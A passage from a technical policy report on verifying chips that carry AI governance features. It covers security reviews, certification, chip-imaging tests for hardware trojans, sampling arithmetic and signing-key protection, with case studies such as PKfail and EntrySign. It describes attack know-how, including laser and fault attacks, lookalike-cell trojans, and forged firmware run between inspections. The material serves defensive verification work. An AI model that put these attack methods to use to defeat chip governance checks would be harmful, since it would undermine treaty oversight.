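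Many defences make successful attacks rarer but don't rule them out. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) recommends hardware sensors because an attacker who keeps the device can go on trying against software defences. If one attempt in a billion succeeds and an owner can make ten a second, success would take about three years on average with one test bench, or 12 days with 100. A successful attack exposes only one chip if the secret is unique to it, but every chip if the whole fleet shares it.

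Invasive analysis comes late because it uses up samples. The laboratory removes the package, thins the silicon and tries to observe or alter the circuits directly. Some optical methods work without this preparation. Tehranipoor's *Security Verification* shows how a laser microscope located the decryption circuit of a commercial FPGA through the back of the chip, without opening the package or leaving a trace. If a treaty relied on tamper evidence, this kind of attack would go undetected. However, the FPGA was made on an older 28-nanometre process, and on a modern accelerator the laser spot would cover many more transistors.

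After the maker repairs the faults, the reviewers test again, because a repair can be incomplete.

| Stage | Output | Possible before first silicon | What has to wait for the final stepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | List of secrets, attackers and exclusions | All of it | A check for late design changes |
| RTL and firmware review | Suspected faults, ranked by severity | Nearly all of it | Review of anything a respin changed |
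| Fuzzing and negative tests | Inputs that produce a wrong response | Tests of firmware on computers and emulators | Full-speed tests on locked chips |
| Side-channel measurement | Size of each leak and traces needed to see it | Estimates from simulation or an FPGA | Final measurements, because layout affects leaks |
| Fault injection | Checks that failed, and how often | Simulated faults in critical checks | Final physical tests |
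| Invasive analysis | Secrets reached, and the effort needed | None | Final tests, after practice on earlier samples |
| Retest | Confirmed repairs and remaining faults | Repairs to RTL and firmware | Repairs to physical weaknesses |

The laboratory can still use first silicon to set up equipment and find large leaks in time for the next respin.

### Fraunhofer's tests of OpenTitan

The closest public example of laboratory testing on a root of trust for servers is *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. The evaluation covers both engineering and production chips. The team tested the main processor, the memory, the cryptographic accelerators and the unit that does arithmetic on very large numbers. They assumed a very strong attacker with physical access to the chip, and used side-channel measurement, electromagnetic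 pulses and lasers. To find where to attack, they exposed the silicon and recorded the faint light that working transistors emit. lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains OpenTitan, supplied special test firmware.

The work led to several hardening measures that will benefit future tape-outs, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. Any hardware changes among them can't be applied to the production chips already in Chromebooks. The partners also improved OpenTitan's open-source test catalogue, which a government with chip samples could use to repeat the measurements.

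Fraunhofer has not published how long its evaluation of the OpenTitan chip took, how many people worked on it, or how many weaknesses they found and how serious these were. Outsiders can tell that a capable laboratory attacked the chip, but not how well the chip resisted. Fraunhofer's laboratory site is certified at EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level, but that certificate does not cover OpenTitan. Fraunhofer has since joined the OpenTitan project as a testing partner, so a treaty state would probably want a second laboratory to test the chip.

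### Google's reviews with AMD and Intel

Google has also reviewed hardware that protects a cloud customer's virtual machine from the company running the server. This is a useful comparison for a governance feature because in both cases the chip has to prove to an outsider what it is running while an untrusted party controls the rest of the machine.

AMD's version depends on its secure processor. Intel's is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Google has reviewed it twice. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) covers version 1.0, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) covers version 1.5. The second review took five months, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. Microsoft had already spent four months on version 1.5 with Intel. Tom's Hardware's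 *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* gives the number of vulnerabilities for the AMD review.

| Review | Team | Time | Findings | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD secure processor | 4 named authors | "Multiple months" | 19 vulnerabilities | Physical attacks on the chip and its memory signals |
| TDX 1.0, Google | 5 named authors | 9 months | 10 security issues | Hardware design, physical attacks and the source code of a start-up check |
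| TDX 1.5, Microsoft | Microsoft researchers with Intel staff | 4 months | Several vulnerabilities | Not stated in Intel's introduction |
| TDX 1.5, Google | 5 named authors | 5 months | 5 vulnerabilities | Attestation signing, the same start-up check and some side channels |

The first TDX review is the best evidence for starting early. The team examined 81 possible lines of attack using source code and documents, without a test machine. The worst fault, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, was that the processor handled interrupts incorrectly when it left a privileged mode, which could let untrusted code run with that mode's privileges. Intel dealt with all ten issues the review found before production, nine by changing code and one by changing its instructions to makers of boot software. Most of the ten were logic errors, and only two were memory errors of the kind that a safer programming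 language prevents.

Version 1.5 added almost 35,000 lines of code. According to Intel, Microsoft reviewed it before release and ended the review with a joint hackathon. Google's team, which this time had hardware to test on, then found five more vulnerabilities in the production version, even though another strong team had already reviewed much the same code. One of the vulnerabilities let the server's operator take complete control of a protected machine.

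Intel fixed the five faults with new firmware. The attestation includes the firmware's security version, so a customer can refuse to trust an old version. AMD took a similar approach after Google researchers reported another flaw, which let an attacker load malicious microcode.

The AMD review also shows that a clean result may hold only for the conditions tested. Cohen and colleagues confirmed that two simultaneous updates could not corrupt the table that records the owner of each memory page. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich later found a timing flaw in how the secure processor first sets up that table. Testing the same rule during start-up as well as in normal operation might have caught the flaw.

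The three Google reviews barely cover physical attacks on the chip. AMD's security model excludes them, the first TDX team had no machine to attack, and the second team concentrated on the TDX firmware. Their results therefore don't carry over to a chip whose owner is the expected attacker.

### Caliptra and the S.A.F.E. programme

The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that an approved firm first checks or writes the threat model. The review then has up to three scopes, each building on the one before. Scope 1 looks for faults in individual components, Scope 2 examines how the components interact, and Scope 3 covers resistance to physical attack. The firm reports to the maker, retests the repairs and,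 if the maker asks, produces a short public report, but it doesn't pass or fail the product.

This is quick and flexible, but the maker controls publication. A maker that wants to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement has to publish the short report, so a missing report should make a buyer suspicious.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed version 0.9 of Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, according to the firm's *Public Report* (2023). Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot ROM and firmware. They reported 26 findings, including one during the retest. None was critical. Two were high-risk, five medium and six low, and the other 13 were for information only.

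One of the high-risk faults was in the boot ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and a gap in the locking could let the ROM approve one firmware image and run another. The Caliptra team corrected the fault before the ROM was built into silicon, where it could not be changed, which is a strong argument for reviewing ROM code early. Kisliakov and colleagues write that all findings were fixed by 13 October, but their own table marks one minor finding as "risk accepted", so a government should read the table as well as the summary.

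The consultants could not review the code fully in thirty person-days. They were still finding a fault above the informational level every two or three person-days on average. They also did not have time to check all of the hundreds of places where the code, which is written in Rust, turns off the language's safety checks.

Later discoveries fell outside the scope of the earlier reviews. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a fault in the Caliptra 2.1 boot ROM that could let an attacker who already controls other parts of the machine silently bypass the firmware check. The fault is again a gap between checking something and using it, combined with a missing address check. Reviewers could look for this class of fault by tracing every value that the ROM reads after approving it.

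The 2023 review also covered only firmware, so it could not have found the leak in Caliptra's circuit for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh found that leak by measuring the circuit's power consumption, as they report in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*.

A review of Caliptra does not cover the accelerator around it. A product must complete a separate audit before its maker can use the Caliptra name, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. AMD has gone further by prototyping a short public audit of its MI300X AI accelerator, according to a Microsoft announcement.

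### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Certification ends in a pass or a fail, unlike a S.A.F.E. review. Under Common Criteria, the maker writes a security target, which sets out the product's boundary, the threats the product should resist and the protections the maker claims for it. The maker pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate those claims, and a government-backed body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

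The EAL number describes how thorough the evaluation was. A separate rating, AVA_VAN, describes the strength of attack the product withstood. Evaluators score an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access it needs. For a root of trust, AVA_VAN is more informative to a buyer than the EAL number. Neither rating covers a function that the maker left out of the security target.

FIPS 140-3, the successor to FIPS 140-2, is narrower and covers a cryptographic module's algorithms, key handling, self-tests and physical protection, at one of four levels. The maker again pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the US and Canadian governments validate the result. A chip could have this certificate for its signing circuit and still count operations wrongly. CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes Caliptra as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", but that is a design aim, and a chipmaker would still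 have to get its own product tested and validated.

The schedule has to allow time for the laboratory's tests and then for the certification body to review its report. The review time depends on the backlog, so a planner should ask both organizations for current figures instead of using an old average. A certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions, so after a respin or security update, the new version may lack a valid certificate until the laboratory has assessed the change.

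In ROCA the keys themselves were weak, but certification has also missed flaws that leak properly generated keys during use. In 2019, TPM-FAIL showed that the signing time of a certified TPM from STMicroelectronics, and of Intel's firmware-based TPM, depended on the secret random number in each ECDSA signature. The researchers could recover private keys by measuring signing times, without opening the computer.

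A laboratory could have caught this timing leak by testing with a known private key. With that key, it could have calculated the secret number used in each signature and checked whether the signing time varied with it.

In 2024, the French security laboratory NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a similar mistake in Infineon's cryptographic library. The duration of one step of the signature depended on the secret number, and NinjaLab detected this from electromagnetic emissions. It reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. These evaluations were probably not all independent, since the scheme lets a product maker rely on an existing certificate for the chip and library inside the product. Applying the same comparison with a known key to that step would have exposed the flaw.

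A certificate does not prove that a chip is secure, but it sets a minimum standard and a scope, and it forces the maker to document its design and let outsiders attack it. EUCLEAK required physical access, special equipment and expert skill. An ordinary thief is unlikely to have these, but a state that operates governed chips may have all three. It makes sense for a government to require a certificate before starting its own review, provided that the security target includes the governance feature and treats the owner as an attacker.

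### When a review is complete

Before relying on a governance feature, a government should be able to confirm each of the following points. None of the published reviews described here would confirm all of them for a governed chip.

- Each government chose at least one review team, and the maker could not limit its tests or stop it from reporting a fault.
- The reviewers had the complete RTL, boot ROM and firmware source. They also had open samples, meaning chips on which they could load test keys and their own programs and switch off individual defences.
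- They repeated the important tests on locked chips of the stepping that will ship, and recorded the number of samples, traces and fault attempts.
- Independent reviewers retested every repair, and both governments approved a written reason for each fault that remains.
- Both governments have the full report. A public version, released once the repairs are in place, gives the team, duration, scope, exclusions, and number and severity of findings.

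## Proving that production chips match the reviewed design

A state may accept that a reviewed design is sound and still doubt that the chips in a data centre were made from it. The reviewers read RTL, and anyone who could change the layout files or the masks afterwards could have added or swapped circuits. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that a single factory employee with access to the files could do this. Engineers call such a change a hardware trojan. No update can remove it, and functional tests will probably miss one that waits for a rare trigger.

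### Does not spy, does not lie

Suppose again that an American company makes the chips and China operates them. China needs assurance that the governance feature doesn't spy on it, and the United States needs assurance that the feature's reports are true. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* sets a standard for inspection equipment that addresses both concerns. The host and the inspectors must each confirm that the equipment matches an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only agreed tasks.

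Satisfying both sides at once is hard because each wants to be the last to handle the equipment. If Beijing has a chip to itself for a final check, Washington will wonder what Beijing did to it. Arms-control laboratories devised a procedure to avoid this problem with measuring instruments. The two sides develop the instrument together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. A host that tampered with one copy would risk the inspectors taking that one home.

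The two governments also worry about different stages of a chip's life. Beijing mainly distrusts the maker and the factory, while Washington is more likely to suspect that the owner altered chips or replaced them with copies after delivery. Beijing can start checking without anyone's permission by taking apart as many of its own chips as it is willing to pay for. It could also buy some anonymously from ordinary resellers, so that the maker couldn't prepare clean samples. But it would still need the maker's layout files to compare the chips against.

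In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose similar checks for separate monitoring devices attached to AI chips. Both sides would vet one simple, open design, and the owner would scan the installed devices and tear down a random sample. The researchers expect even this to be challenging.

### Taking a chip apart

The selection of chips has to be random, and neither state should control it. Each state can pick a secret number and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. After exchanging fingerprints, they reveal the numbers and use the sum to select serial numbers from the full list of chips. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because the fingerprint would no longer match. The inspectors then seal the selected machines and finish any tests that need a working chip, including opening its debug access.

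Next, a laboratory removes the package and strips the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins thousands of images into a map and compares it with the layout files. A cheaper method is to thin the chip from the back and photograph only the lowest layers, which contain the transistors, but this misses changes in the wiring above them. If the designers stored the boot ROM's contents in a wiring layer to make corrections cheaper, images of the transistors would not show which code the chip runs.

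Either method destroys the chip, so inspectors can't use the chips they examine. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no non-destructive way to image a leading-edge chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. They are unsure whether even the destructive method would work on a whole leading-edge chip. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, it so far either requires a particle accelerator or shows too little detail.

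Showing that a chip matches its layout proves that it matches the reviewed RTL only if the layout does too. Inspectors could rerun the design software and compare the results, but Baker and colleagues warn that the software may not produce the same layout twice, and that processing a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. It would be easier for experts from both states to watch the final run before tape-out and keep a fingerprint of the files. If a hurried team skips this step, it will be hard to make up for later.

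### The Bochum experiment

The best public test of the imaging method is a 2023 study by Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany. They had both the silicon and the design files for four chips, made with progressively finer manufacturing processes (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). They couldn't alter the finished chips, so a colleague altered the design files instead, which created the same kind of mismatch. The analysts then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

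*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a detection method that found 37 of 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip's logic. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images with a new method. It averages many images of each cell type, records the positions of the tiny vertical connections, and checks whether each cell on the chip fits another type better than the type specified in the design. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

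| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every replacement, but bright spots in the 65-nanometre images interfered with it. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together because they fail for different reasons.

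The analysis is fairly quick. For the 28-nanometre chip, it took about 26 hours on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review by an analyst. This doesn't include the time spent preparing and photographing the chip.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle on a large chip. The 2023 rate was about one per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a governance block with 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, and an analyst who spent a minute on each could check them in an afternoon. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari. If that amounts to 5 billion cells, the same rate would produce about 1.7 million false alarms, which would take one analyst roughly 14 years to check.

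Inspectors could image only the governance block and trace its connections to the rest of the chip. They would need to trace the connections because even a perfect root of trust is useless if the accelerator can run without it. Imaging only part of the chip would not work for Petrie's licence design, which spreads its blocks across the whole chip.

### Cells that look alike

The 2023 changes were not chosen to be hard to see. To find out what a better-informed adversary could do, Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs had identical patterns of connections. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had some nearly identical pairs. In most of the closest pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs.

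To show why this matters, they altered the layout of Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping a handful of cells made the core treat all software as fully privileged, and the swaps would not have been visible in images like those from Bochum. They tested the altered core in simulation but did not manufacture it.

A better microscope would not solve the problem, because the cells have the same pattern. Imaging that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon could distinguish some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. It might also be the only way to see whether a malicious factory had changed the chemical treatment alone, a type of attack they left out of their study.

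Designers can deal with the lookalike cells at little overhead if, before tape-out, they tell the layout software not to use any cell that resembles another. An adversary could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. On the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, banning nine types of cell increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. Adding this rule after tape-out would require a respin with a full set of masks, so a government should insist on it from the start, however short the schedule.

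All of these results are for processes much older than the ones now used to make AI accelerators, such as 5, 4 and 3 nanometres. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether inspectors could verify a chip made on these newer processes by imaging it. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they base this on four chips, only one of which was at 28 nanometres.

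### How many chips to destroy

If a fraction f of the chips is altered, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − f)^n. Inspectors who want a given level of confidence of catching at least one altered chip therefore need

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − f)

For f = 1% and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to the 299 chips in the earlier example. For f = 0.1%, the inspectors need 2,995 chips. The table applies this formula to a fleet of 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

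| Altered chips in the fleet | Chips to destroy for 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | $9 million |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 1 | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |

The last row comes from a direct count, because the formula assumes a fleet much larger than the sample. If only one chip is altered, the chance of catching it equals the share of the fleet that inspectors destroy.

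The smallest fraction of modified chips that matters depends on which government is checking. Washington wants to know that China is not hiding a large training run. If such a run needed 5,000 chips with false counters, 59 samples would be enough. Beijing is worried about spying, and Harack and colleagues observe that one modified chip inside a trusted group might expose a large amount of sensitive data. No practical sample can rule that out, so Beijing would have to rely on other protections, such as limiting and monitoring every connection that leaves the data centre.

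The formula also assumes that the choice is random and that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. The choice isn't random if the owner can keep some racks off the list or learns the selection early enough to swap chips. A clean result applies only to the day of the selection, so the inspectors have to come back.

If the laboratory recognises an altered chip with probability d, the inspectors should replace f, the fraction of chips altered, with f × d. At d = 50%, the detection rate for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip in 2023, they need 598 chips instead of 299 to catch an alteration present in 1% of chips. This correction works only if misses happen by chance, for example because of dust. If the adversary used a lookalike cell, the laboratory will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample won't help.

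To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could strip 100 copies of a chip to different depths and scan them all at once, since modern chips can have up to 100 layers. This works well if the adversary changed the masks for the whole production run, because every copy has the alteration. But if only 1% of the chips are altered and the change shows in three of 100 layers, then by the same arithmetic each copy has only a 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03% chance of revealing it, and the inspectors would need almost 10,000 chips.

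A state can make verification easier by choosing which chip it has to trust. With FlexHEG, it has to trust the separate processor, while the accelerator that processor supervises can stay unverified. The maker could build the processor on an older manufacturing process, without lookalike cells, and keep it small enough to image completely. Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can verify in this way to be slower than leading ones. The lower speed hardly matters for signing a location report, but it could seriously limit a processor that has to check all the traffic between AI chips.

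### How long arms control took

Governments have tried before to build equipment that both the inspected state and the inspectors could trust. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative. It aimed to let the IAEA monitor material from nuclear weapons while the material was still in classified form, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The three parties negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001, according to Rockwood, and the initiative ended in 2002.

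It ended for political rather than technical reasons. Shea says the parties had made substantial progress at the main facilities, but elections then brought in new administrations, which decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Six years of work produced a model agreement but no working inspections. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think states could still use the agreement.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a narrower task, developing an information barrier. This device measures a warhead, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, explains that inspectors can't examine a warhead freely because that would reveal secrets and breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two countries agreed on a battery-powered design that was as simple as possible, and each built a prototype. According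 to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper for the treaty's review conference, they were still working on the barrier throughout 2010–2015, so two friendly countries had spent about eight years on a device with one function.

These research programmes had no deadline, so a well-funded chip project could probably go faster. But their durations are a reason to doubt that a jointly trusted FlexHEG processor would be ready in the two years that Scher and Thiergart consider enough to design and test one. Their estimate is for the engineering, and two rival governments would also have to agree on every component.

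Chips are harder to verify than information barriers in some ways and easier in others. An information barrier contains ordinary parts that experts can lay out on a bench, and inspectors use it only during a visit. A governed accelerator has billions of parts too small to see, and it stays with its owner for years, processing the owner's secrets. But states can afford to destroy hundreds of chips, which they couldn't do with hand-built prototypes. They can also publish the design of a governance block and pay outsiders to find faults, as Harack and colleagues suggest for verification technology in general.

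The accelerator's own layout, however, is a valuable trade secret that the maker and its government will want to protect. An information barrier might help here too. A sealed computer could compare the maker's layout with the microscope images and show only whether they match. Both states would have to trust that computer, though it could be a simple, slow machine that they build together.

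## Provisioning chips and guarding the signing keys

A chip that matches its reviewed design still can't prove anything until provisioning gives it an identity. The maker, its suppliers or a regulator holds the keys used to certify chips and sign their firmware or licences, so someone who steals a key may not need to attack a chip.

### What a thief could forge

Up to four private keys need protection. The chip signs its reports with its device identity key. The maker's certificate key signs a certificate for each identity key, so an inspector can check that a report came from a genuine chip. The firmware-signing key signs the code that the chip runs. If the chip has a licence feature, a licence-signing key signs the licences that permit it to compute.

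| Private key | Who should hold it | What a thief could forge | Chips affected in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | One chip | That chip's location reports and operation counts | 1 |
| Maker's certificate | The maker | Identities for machines that are not genuine chips | All, because a certificate no longer shows which chips are real |
| Firmware-signing | The maker | Firmware that ignores a limit or a licence | Every chip that accepts the key, usually all |
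| Licence-signing | The licensing authority | Permission to compute, or an order to stop if the design allows one | Every chip that accepts the key, usually all |

A thief with the firmware key may still be unable to produce convincing attestation reports, because they would contain an unfamiliar firmware fingerprint. But according to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's record of past firmware goes back only to the last full restart. An owner could run forged firmware for a month, restart with the genuine version and then pass an inspection. Inspectors would have to request reports often enough to notice a month without valid ones.

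### From blank chip to certified chip

The factory first gives the chip a secret. In Caliptra this is a 512-bit random seed, from which the chip derives its identity key each time it powers up. The chip can generate the seed itself, or factory equipment can generate it and load it. A seed generated on the chip never has to exist outside it, but its unpredictability depends on the chip's noise source. A loaded seed can come from a well-tested generator, but someone could copy it, and faulty equipment could load the same seed into many chips.

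Next, the chip sends out its public key, and a hardware security module connected to the production line signs a certificate for it. An intruder between the two could submit a different key and receive a genuine certificate for a fake chip. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of the request, but its specification leaves factory security to the maker. A mistake is hard to undo because the certificate is not renewable and does not expire until the year 9999.

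The factory then burns the chip's serial number, the fingerprint of the maker's firmware keys and other permanent settings into fuses. Before this, engineers use test keys, and an unprovisioned Caliptra chip will start firmware even if the signing key doesn't match its fuses. That is convenient for laboratory work but unacceptable in a data centre, so the factory has to remove the test keys and confirm that the chip now rejects firmware signed with them.

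Locking comes next, although the order varies between designs. An OpenTitan chip, for example, has to leave its test state before it receives its root key.

The last step is an audit. If a factory provisions 104,000 chips, ships 100,000 and scraps 4,000, the maker should have certified exactly 104,000 different public keys, and it should revoke the certificates of the scrapped chips. If the records show 104,050 keys, 50 of them belong to no known chip. Repeated requests from a station that crashed wouldn't explain the extra keys, because a chip with a fixed seed submits the same public key each time. The auditors should also look for two chips with the same key, which would mean the factory had loaded one seed twice.

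### Ceremonies and split signing

A maker creates its most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted meeting in front of witnesses. Staff start a new hardware security module that has never been on a network, generate the key inside it and divide the means of unlocking the module among several people. If any three of five smart cards can unlock it, a thief needs three cards, and the maker can still unlock it after losing two. The witnesses record each step and each device's serial number so that an auditor can later check that nobody made an extra copy.

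The module prevents the signing key from being copied, but it will sign whatever an authorised user submits. An intruder who takes over the signing server could therefore obtain a valid signature on bad firmware without stealing the key. To prevent this, the maker should require approval from two people on separate computers, and the module should sign only firmware whose fingerprint matches the reviewed version. The maker should also compare the module's log with its own list of releases.

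Caliptra lets the maker and the owner share control of firmware. Once the fingerprint of an owner's key is in the fuses, the chip starts only firmware that both have signed. If the maker were American and the owner Chinese, neither could change the firmware alone, so the maker couldn't install a hidden shutdown function and the owner couldn't remove the operation counter. But the owner could also refuse to sign a security fix, so a treaty would need to set a deadline for signing, after which inspectors would stop accepting reports from the old firmware.

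A licence-signing key raises the same problem more acutely. If only Washington holds the key, it can stop China's chips by refusing to renew their licences. If either government can issue licences alone, licensing restricts neither of them. Requiring both signatures prevents either government from secretly licensing chips, but it also lets either one shut chips down by not signing, so the treaty must specify what happens when a renewal is late.

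### Spare keys and protection against old firmware

A chip can recover from a stolen firmware key only if it is already set up to accept another one. Caliptra's fuses can hold the fingerprint of a list of up to four ordinary firmware keys. Each key has its own revocation fuse, which the maker can blow after the chip ships. Caliptra can also require a second signature, designed to resist quantum computers, that has its own set of spare keys.

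The maker has to create the spare keys before the first chip leaves the factory and store them separately, because a thief who can reach one key in a safe can probably reach all four. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys for one of its quantum-resistant schemes in several hardware security modules in different places.

Before the maker revokes an old key, the chip has to install firmware signed with the new key, restart and show that it works. Otherwise, the chip may have no firmware that it is allowed to run. The chip should also require authorisation to blow revocation fuses, since blowing all four would disable it permanently.

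The chip uses a separate counter to block old firmware. Each release carries a security version number, and the chip refuses any release whose number is below the minimum in its fuses. Caliptra's counter has at least 64 steps, so a maker that raised it every month could use them up in five years and four months. CHIPS Alliance expects makers to raise it sparingly, for releases that correct a serious flaw.

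The counter doesn't protect against a stolen key, because a thief can put any version number on forged firmware. Reviewers should also check the fuse that turns off Caliptra's version protection. The chip's signed measurements include this fuse's setting and the number of the key used to approve the running firmware. But the specification doesn't list the revocation fuses among them, so the maker's new firmware would have to read and report those fuses.

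### Test keys left in products

PCs use a feature called Secure Boot to block unapproved software at start-up, and a master key called the Platform Key controls it. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware, gave PC makers sample code containing a test key that they were supposed to replace. Many PC makers left the test key in place, although its certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST".

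The firmware security company Binarly named this failure PKfail. *PKfail* (2024) found untrusted keys in more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection and listed almost 850 affected devices, from gaming laptops to servers. The private half of one key had leaked. A supplier's employee had apparently published it on GitHub in a file with a four-character password, and it stayed there for at least four months.

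The affected firmware dates from May 2012 to June 2024. The problem became public in 2016, and the number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020 before rising again. In 2019 a firmware distribution service began searching for the warning label, but the search missed keys in compressed files.

The makers could replace these keys because they were in updatable firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a replacement tool. Intel said it no longer supported its affected products, so their owners got less help, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024). No automatic safeguard kept the test keys out of finished products, according to the same notice. A factory tool that compared each key with a list of known test keys would have caught them. Another firmware supplier, Phoenix Technologies, told the centre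 that "all Independent Firmware Vendors have had this problem" at some time.

### Keys stolen from MSI and Nvidia

The theft from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI is a closer precedent for a governed chip, because fingerprints of some of the keys were stored in fuses. Attackers broke into MSI in March 2023 and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. By May, outsiders had found private keys in the data the attackers published.

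The archive contained four keys for Boot Guard, Intel's hardware check on a PC's start-up firmware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives the number of MSI products affected by these keys as 116, but Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) gives 166. Another 27 keys, for signing firmware images, affected 57 products. The archive also held an Intel key used in 14 devices from several manufacturers, so the theft put other companies' customers at risk too.

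The theft soon became public, but the Boot Guard keys are difficult or impossible to replace because their fingerprint is in the fuses of each computer's chipset. Binarly warned that revocation could take years, and Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

MSI could have prevented the copying by keeping the keys in hardware security modules. Searching source code, build machines and release files for private keys would have revealed the danger beforehand. The same search would have helped the laptop maker Clevo, which was found in 2025 to have included two Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package.

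In early 2022, thieves stole two expired certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working, and within days criminals were using them to sign malware. This endangered even Windows PCs that contained no Nvidia product. Nvidia could sign new software with other keys, but blocking the old certificates everywhere risked blocking its genuine old drivers. Testing whether Windows rejected new software signed with an expired certificate would have exposed the weakness. A governed chip should not rely on an expiry date instead of revocation, particularly if its owner can change the clock.

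### AMD's published example key

The EntrySign flaw let Google's researchers produce microcode that AMD's processors accepted as genuine, without stealing a key. The processors check that new microcode comes from AMD, but part of that check used a function that is safe only while its key is secret. AMD used the same key from the first Zen generation until at least Zen 4, and the researchers recognised it as the example key in a NIST publication, as they explain in a message published by Openwall (2025).

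According to TechPowerUp's *AMD "Zen 1" to "Zen 4" Processors Affected by Microcode Signature Verification* (2025), the first Zen processors went on sale in 2017 and Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, so the mistake went unnoticed for about seven years. A reviewer could have found it by searching the design for keys printed in public standards. Sharing even a random key across so many chips would have been a poor choice. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to assume that any secret shared by every chip will become worthless within a number of quarters.

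AMD could fix the check by replacing it with one that doesn't depend on a secret. Its first fixes for server processors reached computer makers on 13 December 2024, 79 days after Google's report. In April 2025 AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products. The makers then had to build the fix into each circuit board's start-up firmware, and at first only MSI had done so, for some of its Zen 5 boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*. The server maker MiTAC's June 2025 notice, *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, repeats AMD's statement that it knew of no real attacks.

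The changeover was still incomplete in April 2026. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a computer with old start-up firmware can't load AMD's newer microcode, because the firmware doesn't support the new signatures. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, supported both formats in its newest release and was still adding that support to older ones. A governed chip would have the same problem if its maker changed the signature format and some owners were slow to update.

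### HDCP's master key

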